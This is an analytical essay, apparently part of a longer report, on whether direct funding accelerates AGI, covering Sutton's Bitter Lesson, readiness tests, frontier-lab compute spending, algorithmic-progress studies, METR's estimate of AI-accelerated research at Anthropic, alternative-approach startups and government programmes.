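Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of language in DARPA's speech programme.

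Sutton thinks that building knowledge into AI systems always helps in the short term and is satisfying for the researcher, but that progress then levels off. Search and learning can keep improving as computers get faster. His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available".

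Opponents of direct funding can use much of this to support their case. The winning methods are general, and the cheaper computers came mostly from an industry with customers outside AI. Researchers on AGI projects with deadlines may also be especially tempted to build knowledge into their systems, because doing so produces results sooner. A patient funder could instead support general research and wait for computers to improve.

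Supporters can answer that somebody has to buy the computation. If its price halves every two years, a tenfold fall takes about 6.6 years, so a laboratory that spends ten times as much today can run an experiment that much sooner than one that waits. GPT-3 came two years after the first GPT and used nearly 4,000 times as much computation. At that rate of price decline, it would have taken about 24 years for the first GPT's budget to buy as much computation as GPT-3 used.

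Buying time this way multiplies the budget by ten for every 6.6 years gained, so gaining about 20 years costs a thousand times the original budget. It also works only if researchers already have a method that can use the extra computation. Sutton's essay is therefore a good argument for direct funding once such a method exists, and against paying a large team to encode human knowledge before then. Levin and Maas cite the essay as a reason why AGI might already have been on the runway in 2020.

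His examples leave out the fact that chess, Go, speech and vision all had clear ways to score a program, so researchers could see whether more computation was helping. People also had to invent general methods such as the transformer, which faster computers alone would not have produced.

### Recognising readiness in advance

The runway idea could easily become circular. If we call the Manhattan Project ready because it worked and the War on Cancer premature because it didn't, "money works on problems that are ready" is true by definition and useless to a funder. Funders have to be able to check readiness before they spend the money, using a test whose predictions could turn out to be wrong.

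Expert opinion is not a very reliable test of whether a problem is ready. Spiegelman was right about cancer in 1971, but the Senate's panel had looked at the same science and disagreed. John Pierce ridiculed the idea of computers understanding speech, but DARPA's programme then met its main targets. Both times, an outsider could have found well-qualified people on both sides, often with a stake in the answer. The National Institutes of Health stood to lose control of cancer research.

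Investors' behaviour is a worse sign, because it makes the reasoning circular in another way. Levin and Maas treat large investments as a sign that a laboratory knows how to use the money, but investors may be copying each other. The heavy investment in expert systems in the 1980s was a false alarm. In 2020 the lack of investment suggested that AGI was not ready for a sprint. Yet within six years OpenAI and its rivals had turned methods very like GPT-3's into systems that can prove open conjectures. If those systems count as AGI, as Norvig's low standard would allow, the runway had probably begun while most investors were putting their money elsewhere.

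Small experiments are a better test of whether a problem is ready. Hoffmann and colleagues used small models to predict that a model a quarter the size of Gopher would beat it with the same compute, and only then trained Chinchilla, which could have proved them wrong. DARPA could have tested expert systems in a similar way before investing heavily in them, by running an existing one on a faster computer to see whether its answers improved.

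A funder can therefore raise spending in stages, perhaps by a factor of ten each time, and continue only if the last increase produced roughly the results expected from the experiments. This rule would probably have ruled out a huge neural network project in the 1980s, when computers were far too slow. That seems right for an Apollo-sized budget, but a small grant may still be a very good investment in a field that isn't ready for concentrated money, as CIFAR's $10 million was well before neural networks had been shown to work well.

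Even this test can only show that the next step is ready for more money. Chinchilla confirmed a forecast about language models, and nobody has a comparable forecast that extends to AGI. If the last step depends on an idea nobody has had, more spending could keep producing the gains predicted from experiments for a while, then stop producing them before reaching AGI.

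## What additional money buys now

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A funder who wants to add to that needs to know what the money already pays for and whether spending more on the same things still helps.

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, spending and model performance, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 AI chips, 17 times as many as two years earlier. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of about 1.2 million and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, though Google DeepMind's total could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

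Anthropic's spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. Josh You puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic's IPO filing lists about $800 billion in chip contracts (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Laboratories use compute to run experiments, train the models they release, and answer users' requests. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which covers both experiments and training. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 was for serving customers.

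Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separated spending on experiments from spending on final training runs. They used figures from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. They estimated the chip-hours each released model had needed, priced them at typical rental rates, and compared the result with total R&D compute spending. They already had a similar estimate for OpenAI.

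| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and training unreleased models. So money given to an AGI company funds a good deal of the exploration that opponents of direct funding want, although the company decides what to explore and usually doesn't publish the results.

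Some of the results still reach other companies. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leading models' answers, and skip many of the failed experiments. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax's higher share for final training is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share isn't, and MiniMax's would be only about 12 per cent without its video models. A funder who just wants AGI sooner has no reason to mind if the money also helps a rival, though an investor in OpenAI might.

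### Better algorithms or bigger computers

A laboratory can improve its models by using more compute or by finding algorithms that use compute more efficiently. Several studies have tried to measure how much each has contributed.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. To account for better algorithms, they fitted a scaling law that could treat a newer model as larger than it was. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. *GATE* (2025), a study modeling AI's economic effects, takes the wider evidence to suggest a halving about once a year.

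In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) restate the 2024 result as a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period, while compute itself grew about ten million times. They tried to find the improvements responsible. Starting from a small transformer, they swapped out one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (the type of recurrent network that preceded the transformer), made training only 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

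That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2017 budgets gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times, which keeps growing at larger budgets.

By this estimate, all the improvements studied had together produced a gain of about 3,360 times by 2023. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the better balance between weights and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for another 3.7. Together, those two make a factor of about 1,300, or 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

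If this is right, two ideas that became more valuable as budgets grew account for much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas. The bigger one came from Google's efforts to improve translation, and the smaller one from DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI.

This is a long extrapolation, though, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates can change them by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the measured progress might come from better training data.

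### Why large laboratories gain the most

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in an appendix why this matters for the value of a new idea. Economists usually assume that

capability = A × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The appendix contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only a laboratory that has the compute to use them:

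capability = min(A, T) × T,

where "min" means the smaller of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a discovery raises A from 1 to 10:

| | Usual formula | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory (T = 1) | Capability rises from 1 to 10 | Capability stays at 1 |
| Large laboratory (T = 10) | Capability rises from 10 to 100 | Capability rises from 10 to 100 |

In the extreme case, a university could make the discovery and be no better off, while a rich company that read the paper would gain tenfold. Real improvements probably lie between the two columns, but the closer they are to the extreme case, the more a funder of new algorithms depends on somebody else's computers to benefit from them.

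*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues the opposite, that returns to compute will diminish until cheap models perform nearly as well as the best. The scaling laws suggest the same. If one laboratory has a hundred times the compute of another and both increase theirs tenfold, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the gap between their errors will shrink by about a third. But a small gap in error can still make a big difference on a long task, and poorer laboratories have less to spend on experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

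### AI that speeds up AI research

Money given to an AGI company now also buys help from its own models. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much this help mattered at Anthropic. They studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gave 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't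 the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although the models can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

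Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Capability depends on both compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
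2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour has increased, then two to three times the progress takes the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra doubts that the company could have achieved this by hiring more people, however many it hired. If Cotra is right, money can now buy a kind of research labour that no funder could have bought five years ago.

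Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up has every reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × R^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and R is compute for R&D.

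The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much progress additional funding buys. The progress from one more unit of R&D compute is proportional to (L/R)^0.55, so it rises only if labour has grown faster than compute. If labour grew tenfold while compute stayed the same, the next unit would add about 3.5 times as much as before. With Cotra's tenfold increase in labour and a fourfold increase in compute, which matches the yearly growth in Anthropic's total compute spending, it would add about 1.7 times as much. These figures leave out the exhaustion of easy ideas, which lowers the return. AI assistance has probably improved the return on direct funding, but by much less than one might expect from a tenfold speed-up in labour.

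*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. An outside investor would want to check that analysis. More money also may not speed up the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on pacing their work.

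### Bets on other methods

Many AI researchers doubt that larger versions of current systems will be enough to reach AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, ran a survey for a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). TechSpot reported that 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to van der Weij, 67 per cent of the respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. Academics know the alternatives to scaling better than most people, but they also have the most to gain if AGI turns out to need more research rather than more data centres.

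Since the survey came out in March 2025, models developed from the same approaches have proved open conjectures, which should make the 76 per cent less confident. These proofs don't refute them, because their doubt was about AGI, and the models still have large gaps. It is also unclear what "current approaches" covers. Someone who considers reinforcement learning on checkable problems a new idea could say the sceptics were right and the new idea arrived quickly.

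Several well-known researchers have started companies to look for something different:

| Company | Founder | Approach | Money | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies | John Carmack, a games programmer, in 2022 | Agents that learn continuously from experience | $20 million at the start | Showed a robot playing Atari games with a real joystick in 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and two others, in 2024 | Undisclosed | About $3 billion by April 2025 | No product by the end of 2025 |
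| Ndea | François Chollet and Mike Knoop, in 2025 | Programs that write other programs to solve new problems | Undisclosed | No major result by the end of 2025 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, after leaving Meta in late 2025 | World models, which predict the consequences of actions | About $1 billion in early 2026 | Very young |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led AlphaGo | Reinforcement learning with little human data | Reportedly sought about $1 billion in early 2026 | Very young |

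None of them made either of the models at the top of Epoch's index in November 2026. That is weak evidence against them, because OpenAI also had little to show for its first two years. But Vicarious and Numenta also had able founders and a different method, and they contributed little to today's models.

These companies are direct bets on AGI too. If the sceptics in the survey are right, a funder should still back AGI research, but of a different kind. The alternatives are also less neglected than neural networks were in 2004. Safe Superintelligence alone has raised about 300 times what CIFAR gave Hinton's group. The neglected ideas now are probably those whose inventors aren't famous.

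### What the spending draws away

Spending on AGI could also delay it by pulling people away from research that AGI will later need. There is good evidence that AI research has moved into companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021.

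Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found in 2021 that academics were more likely to move to industry if they worked on deep learning or their papers had more citations. After the move, their influence rose at first and then declined the longer they stayed, perhaps because companies let them publish less.

In 2020, Joel Klinger and colleagues studied whether AI research was narrowing by measuring the variety of topics in AI papers, and found that it had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic ones, concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute, and had more influence on later work.

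This evidence mostly predates ChatGPT, so the shift may have gone further since. It also doesn't isolate the effect of AGI funding. Companies were hiring these people to improve advertising, search and translation long before most of those companies talked about AGI, and deep learning attracted researchers partly because it worked. In the earlier budget model, though, taking people out of neighbouring fields reduces spillovers to the target, whatever their reason for leaving.

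Equipment is a more obvious constraint. In a 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, most could use no more than eight GPUs at a time. Eight GPUs are enough to study small models, but not to test whether an idea still works in a large one.

Public money for general research in the United States has become less secure. For the 2026 budget year, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by 57 per cent, to $3.9 billion. The agency had already cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion, roughly 3 per cent less than the year before. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than five times that amount, and the foundation has to support every science. A funder who supports a good research group after its grant is cancelled may make an unusually large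 difference, because nobody else was about to fund it.

### A government project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. Five years earlier, such a programme could have outspent every AI company many times over. Epoch AI says the world's spending on AI data centres and equipment is now approaching $1 trillion a year. A programme that took the same share of the economy as Apollo did at its peak would spend about $125 billion a year, or about an eighth of that. A government might therefore do more by combining existing laboratories, chips and power supplies than by adding money.

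Combining the Western projects into one also has drawbacks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that China would respond to an American AGI project, possibly by sabotaging its data centres. Sabotage would defeat the purpose of combining, which is to go faster. Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue that a merger would dangerously concentrate power. It would also remove the advantage that the National Research Council saw in having several independent funders. For example, if there had been only one project in 2016 and it had chosen robots, nobody would have been left to try language models.

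In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. The order requires the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them, and use the models to propose and run experiments. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed agreements to take part, but the stated goal is faster science, so the Genesis Mission is a mission-oriented programme rather than direct funding of AGI.

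Critics noted that the order contained no new money and came from an administration trying to halve the National Science Foundation's budget. They also worried that companies would get valuable public data cheaply. The next month, the department announced about $320 million of early funding, which is what OpenAI now spends on compute every two or three days. The mission could still help AGI research indirectly, because results from real experiments are a kind of training data that money alone can't buy quickly.

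### A donor, an investor and a government

One way to compare funders is to ask how far ahead of schedule their money would put OpenAI's compute budget. If the budget is $50 billion and triples every year, then an extra X billion dollars puts it ahead by

ln(1 + X/50) / ln 3 years.

| Funder | Extra money for one year | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Small donor | $10 million | About an hour and a half |
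| Large investor | $10 billion | About two months |
| Government, on Apollo's scale | $125 billion | About 14 months |

These estimates are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because they assume that OpenAI could buy chips and electricity without raising their prices and that nobody else would have supplied the money. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their growth will depend more on how fast manufacturers can make chips. Extra funding would then divert more chips from rivals than it would add to the total supply.

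A large investor can make more difference by starting a laboratory with a different method, or by funding one through a bad year. Thiel backed DeepMind when few others would. But a famous researcher with no product can now raise several billion dollars, so an investor has to look harder for a laboratory that wouldn't get the money anyway.

Governments can do things that investors have little reason to do. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that giving American academics a shared supply of compute and data would cost $2.6 billion over six years, less than three weeks of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026. The shared supply would let universities test more of their ideas at a useful scale. Governments can also speed up permits for power stations and data centres, which may soon affect when AGI arrives more than another grant would.

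A small donor can't buy a noticeable amount of frontier compute, but $10 million pays for a lot of people and small experiments. Small experiments can mislead when an idea's advantage appears only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues addressed this problem by training a series of models, all small enough for a university, and measuring how quickly the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A donor could fund the same kind of test on methods that the big laboratories ignore, and publish the results so that a company with enough chips could take up anything promising. The donor would rely on that company for the last and most expensive step, much as CIFAR relied on Nvidia.
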